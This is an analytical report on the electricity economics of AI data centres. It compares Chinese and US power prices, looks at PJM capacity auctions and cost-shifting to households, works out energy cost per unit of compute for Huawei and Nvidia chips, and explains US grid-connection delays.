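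Some data centres buy power directly from wind and solar farms rather than through the ordinary grid. In May 2026, a project in Zhongwei, in the north-western Chinese region of Ningxia, started supplying data centres from 500 MW of solar panels (Xie, 2026, *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*). The developers plan to add 1.5 GW of wind power. If the panels run at a fifth of their maximum output on average over the year, they provide about 100 MW, all of it in daylight. A data centre running around the clock also needs wind, batteries or the grid, so the price of the solar power alone would be a poor guide to its electricity costs. *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu, 2026) lists wind, solar and batteries as sources of cheaper and more reliable power for Chinese data centres.

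Yew and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that China generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and aims to add 1,500 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030. Particle.news cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030. Spare capacity tends to hold prices down, but it doesn't guarantee cheap power for every data centre, because electricity from a distant province is useful only if there are lines to carry it.

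Most Chinese data centres are still in and around eastern cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US*. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies says in the article that these places have their own power supply difficulties and have restricted new data centres. Flowers and Thompson expect Chinese data centres to use 479 TWh in 2030, with 148 TWh (31%) used in Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang, none of which is in the far west.

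Government decisions also influence Chinese prices more than most American ones. The state sets network tariffs province by province and limits how far the price of coal power can move from an official benchmark. Coal remains the base of the electricity system, so these rules affect data centres even in provinces with a lot of wind power. Local governments can lower the price further to attract investment. If they do, taxpayers or other customers pay part of the cost, and the 3-cent price would overstate how cheaply China can produce electricity.

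The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's large technology companies rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own. A company that rents computers in a state-backed centre pays a rental fee and may never see the electricity price. The fee could reflect a subsidy for the power, the chips or both.

On this evidence, a well-placed site in Inner Mongolia could plausibly pay about half as much for electricity as a site in Texas, but a data centre near Shanghai could pay as much as the Texan site or more. The average price difference between China and the United States is probably smaller than headlines suggest, because American developers can also choose states with cheap electricity, and many have.

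### Capacity prices in PJM

In PJM, which serves 67 million people and the world's largest cluster of data centres, data centres have become numerous enough to change the price of electricity rather than take it as given.

PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and buys enough capacity to meet it, plus a reserve. Power plants offer capacity at different prices in an auction. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, and pays every accepted plant the same price. A few gigawatts of extra demand can therefore raise the cost of all the capacity, including capacity from plants that have been running for decades. At the volume PJM bought in July 2026, each $10 increase in the price per megawatt-day adds about $505 million a year to the total cost.

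The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the results of the last five main auctions. The right-hand column shows each price per unit of energy used by a site with a load factor of 0.7.

| Delivery year | Capacity price per megawatt-day | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $1.70 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $16.10 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (capped) | $19.60 |
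| 2027/28 | $333.44 (capped) | $19.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (capped) | $19.30 |

For the site in the earlier example, which can draw 1.2 MW, the yearly capacity charge rises from about $13,000 to $142,000, an increase equal to 22% of its original $590,000 bill. Utilities usually base the charge on how much power a customer draws during the grid's few busiest hours, so a site that cut its consumption then would pay less.

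PJM's forecast of peak demand for 2027/28 was about 5,250 MW higher than its forecast for the year before, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the increase to data centres. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculates what the auctions would have cost without data centres. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres caused $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the July 2026 auction, or 38%. He put their share of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46%.

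According to Utility Dive, PJM's market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the costs in the December 2025 capacity auction to data centres, including $6.2 billion for sites that haven't been built yet but might open by 2027/28. If developers cancel some of those projects, PJM's customers will already have committed to pay for capacity that isn't needed.

The $16.4 billion total is the price multiplied by the quantity, and customers don't pay all of it (PJM, 2026). Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so a high auction price costs them less or even benefits them. Data centres also pay capacity charges. Spread evenly over 67 million people, $6.3 billion would be about $94 each per year, but household bills should rise by less than that for both of these reasons.

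The price cap, by contrast, hides part of the effect. An earlier capped auction would have cost $3.2 billion, or 20%, more without the cap, according to the monitor's figures in Utility Dive. In the latest auction, PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard. The extra demand therefore also exposes customers to a higher risk of power cuts, which doesn't appear on their bills.

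Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, warn that a cap can make such shortages worse by discouraging investment in new plants. The July auction attracted 525 MW of new generation and upgrades to existing plants, down from 774 MW in the previous one. But the capped price was still more than 11 times the price for 2024/25, so the cap is unlikely to be the only obstacle. According to the New Jersey investigation, uncertainty about data-centre growth and PJM's own rules is also an obstacle. PJM also held this auction less than two years before the delivery year, instead of the usual three, which left too little time to plan and build a large power station.

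### Whether other customers pay more

Elsewhere, the evidence that data centres raise prices is weaker. The IEA found only a weak relationship between changes in electricity demand and changes in inflation-adjusted retail prices from 2019 to 2024 across US states, EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. US states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases.

Growth in data centre demand can raise or lower the network costs that other customers pay. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year to run and its customers use 20 TWh a year, so network costs are $50 per MWh. Data centres then add 5 TWh of annual demand. If the existing lines can handle it, the cost falls to $40 per MWh. If the utility has to spend another $500 million a year on new lines, the cost rises to $60. Existing customers pay the same as before if the extra spending is $250 million a year.

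For much of the past two decades, American demand was flat and many grids had spare capacity, so more demand often meant cheaper power. The IEA compares this to an airline that can lower its fares on a route with reliably full planes. But spare capacity is running out in the places where data centres cluster. The IEA's comparison of electricity demand and prices uses averages for whole states and countries, which can hide local increases, and it doesn't adjust for fuel prices or taxes. It also ends in 2024, before the jump in PJM's capacity price took effect in June 2025. The weak relationship up to 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what PJM's customers will pay in 2027.

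Forecasts are more pessimistic. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report for Virginia's legislature which found that a typical household could pay $37 a month more because of the infrastructure data centres need. They also cite a national projection, which includes cryptocurrency mining, that electricity costs will rise by as much as 57% in the worst-affected region by 2030. Both results depend on how many of the planned sites developers build.

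Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, reach a similar conclusion using a simple economic model. Existing users are likely to lose in the short run, when supply can't expand quickly, and the size of the loss depends on the local market. This fits both the national averages and what has happened in PJM. Grids with spare capacity can absorb a data centre cheaply, but in PJM demand has grown faster than generating capacity.

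Network upgrades for a data centre can shift costs to other customers even where capacity is plentiful. A utility that builds a substation for a data centre normally recovers the money through its rates over several decades. If those rates apply to all customers, households pay part of the cost from the start, and they pay most of what remains if the data centre closes after ten years or never reaches its planned size. However, a data centre that uses existing lines may pay more in network charges than it adds in costs.

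### Tariffs meant to prevent cost-shifting

Many US utilities now have special tariffs for very large customers. The IEA counts 24 states where regulators or utilities have approved or proposed such measures. A developer may have to provide a financial guarantee in case it never builds the data centre, and may also have to agree a schedule for increasing its consumption. Some tariffs include a fee for closing early, and others require a minimum payment for up to 20 years, however much electricity the site uses.

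Suppose a data centre reserves 100 MW but never draws more than 50 MW. Under an ordinary tariff, it might pay network charges for only 50 MW, even though the utility has built lines for 100 MW. With a minimum charge of 80% of the reserved capacity, it would pay for 80 MW. The minimum charge protects other customers from most of the shortfall and discourages the developer from reserving capacity it doesn't expect to need.

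The IEA expects these tariffs to protect utilities, but it is less sure about households. A 20-year commitment recovers the full cost only if the charge is high enough. Some tariffs cover only the line and equipment that connect the site, not the upgrades it requires deeper in the network. The new rules may also not apply to costs from earlier connections. Few states have passed laws requiring data centres to pay all the costs they cause. In Georgia, legislators abandoned a bill that would have banned utilities from passing the cost of data-centre investments on to other customers, and chose more flexible protections.

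Microsoft has committed to cover the cost of the electricity infrastructure its data centres need. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres.

Bowring argues in Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules, and the design of the auction supports that view. All customers buy capacity in the same auction, so a data centre that pays for its own substation and its own share of capacity can still raise the price for everyone else, and a tariff for network costs does not prevent this.

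Bowring proposes taking data centres out of the main auction. They would contract for their own power plants, and PJM would hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that could not. Other customers would no longer pay for data centres that might never open, and data centre companies would pay the full price of new power stations. PJM has chosen a more limited step that keeps data centres in the main auction. In July 2026 it planned a one-off auction for the missing 6.8 GW, with the costs divided according to each state's preferences. The next main auction, for 2029/30, is due in December 2026 and is the last of the four covered by the agreed price cap.

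## Energy cost per unit of compute in the United States and China

A Chinese data centre with Huawei chips spends less on electricity per unit of compute than a US data centre with recent Nvidia chips only if its electricity price is less than about 40% of the US price. If the US price is 9 cents per kWh, the Chinese price has to be below about 3.6 cents. Most published Chinese prices are higher, though the lowest is below 3.6 cents.

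### The two sites compared

For Huawei's Horinger campus, the comparison uses 2.1 MW of IT power per thousand H100e, which Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and chip data. For Colossus 2, it uses 0.83 MW, calculated from Nvidia's specifications for the B300. Epoch AI estimates 0.84 or 0.85 MW for the site itself. With a PUE of 1.2 and a load factor of 0.7 at both sites, each megawatt of IT power uses about 7,360 MWh a year.

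| | US site, 9 cents | Chinese site, 6 cents | Chinese site, 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power per thousand H100e | 0.83 MW | 2.1 MW | 2.1 MW |
| Electricity per year | 6,110 MWh | 15,450 MWh | 15,450 MWh |
| Yearly cost per thousand H100e | $550,000 | $930,000 | $460,000 |

If the American operator pays 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Chinese operator spends 69% more on electricity for the same rated computing capacity at 6 cents, and 16% less at 3 cents. The 9 cents is a typical US industrial price, and Colossus 2's actual price may differ. Epoch AI notes that xAI installed gas turbines to power the site quickly.

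*AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* (Weijin Research, 2025) makes the same kind of calculation with different inputs. It assumes that Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's GB200 rack, and that electricity costs 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9.1 cents in the United States. Multiplying 2.3 by 5.6/9.1 gives about 1.4, so the electricity cost per operation is about 40% higher in China. The English translation mistakenly describes this as "140% more electricity per FLOP", when the result is 140% of the US cost.

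### The break-even price

The Chinese price at which the two bills are equal is:

**Break-even Chinese price = US price × (US IT power × US PUE) ÷ (Chinese IT power × Chinese PUE)**

With the same PUE at both sites, this is 9 × 0.83 ÷ 2.1 = 3.6 cents. The load factor cancels if it is the same in both countries. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the base case | Break-even Chinese price |
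|---|---|
| None | 3.6 cents |
| Chinese PUE of 1.1 | 3.9 cents |
| Chinese PUE of 1.34 | 3.2 cents |
| US price of 7 cents | 2.8 cents |
| US price of 5.5 cents (Houston) | 2.2 cents |
| US site with Amazon's Trainium2 chips (1.33 MW) | 5.7 cents |
| Chinese site as efficient as VNET's in Ulanqab (1.8 MW) | 4.2 cents |
| Horinger at 141,000 H100e | 6.2 cents |
| Horinger at 36,000 H100e | 1.6 cents |

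Cooling has little effect on the break-even price. Even a PUE of 1.34, which the Global Times (2026) gives as the official average for China's largest sites, lowers it by only 0.4 cents. Uncertainty about Horinger's chips has a much larger effect. The last two rows use the ends of Cottier and Bye's 90% interval, which probably overstates the uncertainty in power per unit of compute.

Other evidence on Huawei's 910C chip suggests a narrower range. Epoch AI's figures for Ulanqab give the break-even price of 4.2 cents in the table. If a 910C delivers only 60% of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's tests found, that price falls to 2.9 cents.

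The Economist, citing official figures, puts the price for Chinese data centres at around 3 cents, which is at or below the break-even price on most of these assumptions. Fortune (2026) reports prices as low as 5 cents in the western provinces of Ningxia and Gansu, and Weijin Research puts subsidised prices in the national computing hubs at just under 5.6 cents. At either of these two higher prices, a site with Huawei chips would pay more for energy per unit of compute than a US site paying 9 cents.

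Subsidies can close the gap. According to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, in November 2025 China began subsidising up to half the electricity cost of data centres that use Chinese chips, partly to offset the chips' extra power use. The full subsidy would cut an operator's price from 6 cents, well above the break-even price, to 3 cents, just below it, and the public would pay the other 3 cents.

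### ChinaTalk's model of a 400 MW site

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the cost of building a 400 MW data centre and running it for three years. It assumes a PUE of about 1.11 and sets aside 48 MW for ordinary processors and storage. That leaves 312 MW for AI systems, enough for 2,154 GB200 racks in the United States. In China, the same power would run 520 CloudMatrix systems or about 29,500 servers with eight Nvidia H200s each. The model includes the H200 because the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the chip to China.

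The table uses ChinaTalk's inputs, with the electricity bills recalculated. A PFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second.

| Three-year cost | US, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $568 million | $378 million | $378 million |
| Staff | $184 million | $33 million | $33 million |
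| Total | $10.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Usable compute (PFLOPS) | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Electricity per PFLOPS | $2,290 | $2,960 | $1,670 |
| Total per PFLOPS | $41,700 | $54,500 | $73,400 |

ChinaTalk puts the three-year electricity bill at about $350 million in China and just under $600 million in the United States. Its stated inputs are an average draw of 240 MW and prices per kWh of 6 cents in China and 9 cents in the United States. Over 26,280 hours, these give bills of $378 million and $568 million. The saving in China is therefore a third, rather than the "nearly 40%" stated in the article.

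Electricity per unit of compute costs 29% more at the Chinese site than at the US site if the Chinese site uses Huawei's systems, and 27% less if it uses H200s. But the H200s are much more expensive to buy. By ChinaTalk's figures, the total cost per PFLOPS with H200s is 76% higher in China than in the US, although ChinaTalk concludes that China would get a similar amount of compute per dollar. The total costs would be equal only if an eight-chip H200 server cost about $207,000. ChinaTalk assumes $450,000, and the bottom of its price range is $322,500.

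### How far the result depends on the assumptions

ChinaTalk calculates usable compute from memory bandwidth rather than the chips' rated speeds. It assumes that memory bandwidth limits each system's speed and that the chips perform 200 operations for every byte they read, so usable compute is memory bandwidth multiplied by 200. This favours Huawei because, according to SemiAnalysis, CloudMatrix's power disadvantage is smaller per unit of memory bandwidth than per operation.

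At rated 16-bit speed, electricity per unit of compute costs 66% more at the site with CloudMatrix than at the US site, close to the 69% in the comparison of Horinger and Colossus 2. It costs 11% more at the site with H200s, which therefore loses its advantage over the US site. The H200 reaches full speed at about 206 operations per byte, CloudMatrix at 244 and the GB200 rack at 313. ChinaTalk's figure of 200 is just below the lowest of these. Any lower figure gives the same ratios between the sites, but at 280 or more, electricity per unit of compute is no longer cheaper at the H200 site than at the US site.

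Generating answers for a few users at a time takes few operations per byte, while the large matrix multiplications in training take many. Training also includes steps that do little arithmetic, and ChinaTalk describes 200 operations per byte as a rough average for it. The H200's electricity advantage is therefore more plausible for running models than for training them.

ChinaTalk also puts the H200's threshold at 417 operations per byte, about twice the correct figure. It seems to have used a speed that assumes sparsity, the shortcut of skipping zeros. The error doesn't affect the table, because 200 operations per byte is below both figures. But it explains why the article gives the H200 site a higher peak speed than the GB200 site, when the H200 site's peak speed is about 40% lower at comparable ratings.

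Hardware prices are less certain than electricity prices. ChinaTalk assumes $2.6 million for a GB200 rack and $8 million for a CloudMatrix system. It leaves out the cost of the network connecting the racks or systems, and of the ordinary processors and storage, although it does reserve power for the processors and storage. A reader pointed out that the American total works out at about $26 billion per gigawatt, well below the $40 to $60 billion that Nvidia's Jensen Huang usually gives.

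Epoch AI's figure of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking implies a price of about $3.8 million per GB200 rack. At that price, the CloudMatrix site's total cost per PFLOPS is about 5% higher than the US site's, instead of 31%. This comparison is too favourable to Huawei, because its site would also need a wider network, but it shows that hardware prices can easily outweigh the whole electricity bill.

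The assumed three-year life matters less, because the CloudMatrix site would still cost 29% more per PFLOPS if both sites ran for six years without new hardware. Electricity would rise to about 10% of the total cost at both. ChinaTalk acknowledges that chips can last much longer than three years, but says replacing them becomes worthwhile at roughly that point. Three years understates the life of the buildings much more, since they should outlast several generations of chips.

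### Electricity's share of the total cost

In ChinaTalk's model, electricity is about 5% of the three-year cost at the GB200 and CloudMatrix sites and 2% at the H200 site. In Epoch AI's model of a typical 1 GW American site with GB200 racks, each megawatt of IT power costs $8.5 million a year. This includes the cost of equipment and buildings, spread over their expected lives, and a return on the capital. Electricity accounts for about $590,000 of the total, or 7%, at 8.34 cents per kWh, a PUE of 1.14 and 71% utilisation.

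Electricity's share of the yearly cost depends on how long the computing equipment lasts. With a three-year life, the yearly cost rises to about $13 million per megawatt, and electricity is less than 5% of it. With a seven-year life, the cost falls to about $7 million, and electricity's share is a little over 8%.

Because electricity is a small share of the total cost, cheap electricity can do little to offset expensive hardware. If the CloudMatrix site in ChinaTalk's model got free electricity, it would still cost $51,600 per PFLOPS, 24% more than the US site. Inefficient chips don't make a site unaffordable either. At 6 cents per kWh, Horinger's extra electricity costs about $380,000 a year per thousand H100e, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $32 million per thousand H100e.

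Epoch AI's estimate doesn't provide a similar figure for Horinger. It puts the cost of the campus at $6.4 billion, or $37.6 million per megawatt of IT power, compared with $37.8 million for Colossus 2. These figures are so close that Epoch AI probably applied the same cost per megawatt to both, which would miss any difference between Chinese and American prices for chips or construction.

### Cheap power against scarce chips

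Several prominent people and companies think electricity gives China an advantage in AI. Lin Boqiang of Xiamen University told The Economist that this advantage should more than make up for China's weaker chips by the late 2020s. Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies told Fortune that China has practically unlimited cheap energy while the United States faces a "massive energy bottleneck". OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" between the two countries, and Yew and Wen report Elon Musk's prediction that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world.

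Most of this concerns how much computing capacity China can build, not what a unit of it costs. The argument about electricity is strong on capacity. Weijin Research's American publisher cites an estimate by Macquarie, a financial group, that China's AI sector will need only 1 to 5% of the power capacity the country added in the past five years through 2030, compared with 50 to 70% for the United States. With that much power available, China can accept chips that use 2.5 times as much of it, as long as it can get enough chips.

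China's present stock of chips supports the same point. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million H100e based on chip supply and one of 2.8 million based on demand. If all 2.7 million were as inefficient as Horinger's, they would use about 42 TWh a year, or 0.4% of the electricity China generated in 2025. Actual use in China is presumably lower, because the total includes Nvidia chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

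The opposing case is that China can't get enough chips to use its spare power. The Economist cites a UBS forecast that China will build another 25 GW of AI data centres by 2029. Filling them with 910Cs at Horinger's efficiency would take about 13 million chips, and Huawei had sold about 907,000 by the end of March 2026. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts demand for Chinese AI chips at over 4.2 million and the capacity of SMIC's most advanced lines at about 2.6 million a year. Huawei has also postponed the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

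Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations reaches a similar figure for 2026, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production. High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. More electricity would not increase Huawei's memory supply or its compute per gigabyte.

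Lin's claim is therefore hard to support if it means that cheap power will offset the shortage of chips within a few years. As a claim about electricity bills, it is true for operators that pay about 3 cents but not for those that pay 6. The chip-supply argument also mostly leaves out the United States, where an operator may have the chips and still wait years for a grid connection.

### Idle data centres in China

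The comparison so far has assumed that Chinese and American chips are used equally heavily. Reports of idle Chinese data centres cast doubt on that, though they don't all measure the same thing. A JPMorgan report cited an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (心智观察所, 2026) objects that the figure mixes ordinary data centres with AI ones. The article lists five meanings of "utilisation" in the industry, including the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of equipment that is switched on and how heavily the chips are used.

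The best national figure for how much of China's AI data centre capacity is used comes from CAICT, a government research institute. In 2025 the country's AI data centres could have supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours (a card-hour is one AI chip card running for one hour), and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, estimates average use at about 30%.

Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud also puts average utilisation below 30%. In *警惕算力泡沫*, 科技四少 (2026) breaks this down into two factors, with chips running at about 60% of their rated speed and carrying about half the load they could, which together give 30%. Only the second factor measures idleness. Chips everywhere fall short of their rated speed, and the think tank interface reports utilisation of 30 to 40% in shared clusters generally, so 30% is not by itself evidence that Chinese sites do worse.

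Utilisation also varies widely around the average. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle, and leading platforms reach 90 to 95% utilisation. At one AI computing park in western China, a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips has filled less than 20% of its racks. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the underuse of weaker chips to incompatible software and poor coordination between supply and demand. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) accepts that vacancy is high but calls it a lazy assumption that China's data centres are empty.

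Local governments helped create the surplus. 赛格大道 explains that officials are judged on investment, racks and rated computing capacity, while AI companies care about the cost of running their models. The Strategist reports that some western data centres run at 20 to 30% of capacity, partly because they lack fast network links, skilled workers and nearby customers. The policy goal is more than 60%.

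Idle chips raise the hardware cost of each useful computation proportionally more than the electricity cost, because an idle server draws less power. Suppose two identical sites keep their chips busy 74% and 37% of the time. Hardware cost per useful computation is twice as high at the second site. The H100 server tested at Brookhaven drew 7.92 kW in training and 1.86 kW when idle, so the second site would use 29% more electricity per useful computation. If the Chinese site were the less busy one, its break-even price would fall from 3.6 to about 2.8 cents. An empty rack holds no chips and draws no power, so it wastes only the building and the grid connection.

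Idle chips are often in the places with the lowest electricity prices. Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai network executive, says in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* that regions with cheap power lack customers, and that power is short where the customers are. An underused western site that pays 3 cents per kilowatt-hour could therefore have a higher cost per useful computation than a busy one that pays 6. Ulanqab is an exception because it has cheap electricity and is fairly close to Beijing. Its operating and planned data centre capacity had reached about 12.5 GW by June 2026, compared with about 1.2 GW online in 2025.

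## How a data centre is connected to the US grid, and how long it takes

In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, a new site that needs more than 100 MW may wait up to seven years for a grid connection, while the data centre may take only one or two years to build. Engineering studies account for part of the gap, but building new lines and substations and waiting for scarce equipment probably account for more of it.

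A data centre developer applies to the local utility for a grid connection, and the company that owns the nearby high-voltage lines (often the same company) designs it. Where PJM operates the grid, it then checks that the new equipment won't harm the rest of the network. State regulators oversee retail electricity service and decide where lines can go. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.

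### From request to first power

The developer submits a request with a location, a maximum load and a target date, usually along with a fee. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, charges a non-refundable $10,000 and takes a $100,000 deposit for its first study, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). SPP takes another $200,000 if engineers have to simulate how the site's electronics respond to very fast disturbances.

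Engineers then model the grid with the new load added. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, particularly when demand is high or another line has failed, and for places where the voltage would fall too far. They list the upgrades the site needs and estimate their cost and construction time. FERC considers 60 to 90 days enough for this work.

The developer and the utility then agree on who pays for the upgrades, and the developer often backs the agreement with a financial guarantee. The utility can then build a substation, which lowers the voltage of the incoming power, and sometimes miles of new line. It has to order transformers and circuit breakers (switches that cut off faulty equipment), and a large new line generally needs state approval. Once the equipment works, the site starts to draw power, usually far less than its maximum at first.

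The table gives rough times for each step. The longer study times come from two Virginia projects, and the others vary widely between sites.

| Step | Typical time | What can happen in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Request and deposit | Weeks | Buying land, designing the building |
| Engineering study and choice of upgrades | 2 to 3 months at FERC's target, 16 to 22 months in Virginia | Local building permits |
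| Agreement on costs | A few months | Ordering equipment, if someone accepts the risk |
| State approval of new lines | 9 to 12 months | Manufacture of equipment |
| Delivery of large transformers and breakers | 2 to 4 years | State approval, most construction |
| Building the substation and lines | 1 to 3 years | Building the data centre |
| First power | Days, then years of growth to full load | Installing servers |

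The total wait depends heavily on which steps overlap. Suppose the study takes 16 months, the agreement 3, state approval 12 and construction 18, and the transformer arrives 36 months after it is ordered. These steps take 85 months, or just over seven years, if they happen one after another. If the utility orders the transformer as soon as the study ends, it arrives in month 52, three months after the other work is finished, and the total falls to a little over four years. Cutting the study to three months would save another 13 months, but the wait would still be more than three years.

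Ordering a transformer early is risky because someone has to pay for it if the project doesn't go ahead. A utility with many similar projects can take that risk more easily because it can use the transformer on another one.

### The Devlin substation

Devlin is a new substation for a data centre complex in Bristow, Virginia. The complex gets its electricity from a local cooperative, NOVEC, which relies on the high-voltage lines of Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility. NOVEC therefore asked Dominion for a new delivery point, where power leaves Dominion's lines.

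Dominion (2025) presented the need for the substation at a planning meeting in March 2023 and its proposed solution 16 months later, in July 2024. NOVEC had asked for service by 1 May 2026, 38 months after the first meeting. The full wait is longer, because NOVEC made its request before that meeting.

The project also needed approval from Virginia's State Corporation Commission for a new power line between the Devlin and Hornbaker substations. Dominion Energy (2025) applied on 14 March 2025. The timetable set deadlines for notifying landowners, testimony from other parties, a report by the commission's staff and Dominion's reply, all before public testimony on 30 September. That left seven months for a decision and any construction that had to wait for it.

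Dominion's plan dates from October 2025, so it doesn't show whether power arrived on schedule in May 2026. The plan gives an initial load of 0.7 MW, rising to 111 MW in 2029. The initial load is enough for lighting and tests but supports only a few hundred H100s. Part of the three-year rise reflects the time needed to fill the buildings rather than a grid delay. Still, measuring the wait only until first power can make a connection look much faster than it is.

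### Waits in Virginia, Ohio, Texas and Georgia

Dominion's estimate of up to seven years dates from 2024. Axios (2024) reported that large connections had previously taken three to four years, and that Dominion said they would take one to three years longer. A Dominion executive said the longer waits had already existed for some time. According to Bloomberg (2024), they applied only to sites above 100 MW that Dominion had not yet evaluated.

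Dominion's queue has grown from about 40,000 MW of data centre requests in December 2024 to about 70,000 MW of large-load requests by February 2026, nearly three times the highest demand it has ever served (JoJack (2026), in *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). About 25,000 MW of this is projected to connect before the end of 2031. The other 45,000 MW has no projected date, so a wait of "up to seven years" may be optimistic for a developer who applies now.

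To connect 25,000 MW by the end of 2031, Dominion would have to connect a little over 4,000 MW a year. New requests arrive roughly six to nine times as fast, at 2,000 to 3,000 MW a month. Dominion studies about ten large requests at a time and caps each project at 300 MW, according to News From The States. Ten projects at the cap total 3,000 MW, about as much as Dominion receives in requests in a busy month.

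The stages before construction can take nearly two years. For the Alto substation, which will serve a data centre in Stafford County, Dominion presented the need in December 2023 and a solution 22 months later, in October 2025 (Dominion, 2026).

The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in the Columbus area in March 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry the extra load. State regulators cleared the way for new agreements in July 2025, so a developer who arrived just after the pause began had to wait more than two years to start the ordinary connection process. AES Ohio, which serves the Dayton area, told FERC that it expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak demand.

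Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). By late 2025, large customers there had asked to connect more than 200 GW of demand, compared with a record peak of about 85 GW for the whole grid. Developers will probably never build most of the projects behind these requests, so the total is a poor guide to how long a serious project will wait.

Georgia has no regional grid operator. Georgia Power, the main utility, owns both power plants and lines, so a developer can negotiate supply and connection with one company. The utility agrees a connection date with each large customer, which makes waits hard to compare with Dominion's.

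Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of data centre projects nationally to miss the one-to-two-year schedule their developers hope for (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). This is one insurer's forecast, but it fits the Virginian figures, since even Dominion's older wait of three to four years is longer than that schedule.

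### The eight-year queue is for power plants

Data centres connect to the grid through load connection, which is separate from the generator interconnection process for power plants. Articles about data centres often mention a wait of more than eight years in PJM, but this is the time power plants take from requesting interconnection to starting operation.

| | Load connection | Generator interconnection |
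|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A data centre, or a utility on its behalf | A power plant developer |
| Who handles the request in PJM | The local utility or transmission owner | PJM |
| Purpose of the study | To check that the grid can deliver power to the site | To check that the grid can carry the plant's output |
| Reported time | Up to seven years for large sites in Northern Virginia | A median of five years nationally, more than eight years in PJM |

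The national figure comes from Berkeley Lab, a federally funded research centre, and covers plants that started operating in 2025. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) gives the median wait as under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. These figures cover only plants that completed the process, so they leave out the many projects that developers abandoned.

PJM's long waits partly reflect an old backlog. In July 2026 it began the last of three study phases for a group of plants, according to PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026). Under the rules, this group covers requests made by September 2021, apart from some projects PJM added later. Many of these developers had therefore waited almost five years before they could sign a final agreement, let alone start building. A plant that applies today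 goes through a newer process and may have a shorter wait.

The queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid can also delay data centres, even those with a finished substation. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies explains in Fortune that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably. If new plants are late, a data centre may have to wait for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when supply is short.

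In June 2026 FERC accepted PJM's fast track for up to ten large requests a year, covering new power plants and upgrades to existing ones. Developers still have to get turbines and build the plants, so the fast track will do little for a data centre that needs power in 2027.

### Duplicate and speculative requests

A connection request costs little compared with a data centre, so developers have reason to make several. A company that wants one 300 MW site might apply to three utilities and build wherever it can get power first. The three utilities then see 900 MW of demand in total, at least 600 MW of which will never appear. Other developers apply before they have a tenant or financing, because a place in the queue makes their land more valuable.

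These requests also slow down serious projects. Engineers spend time on projects that nobody will build. They may have to assume that everything earlier in the queue will be built, so they can conclude that a later project needs a power line that turns out to be unnecessary. If an earlier project drops out, they may have to redo the later project's study.

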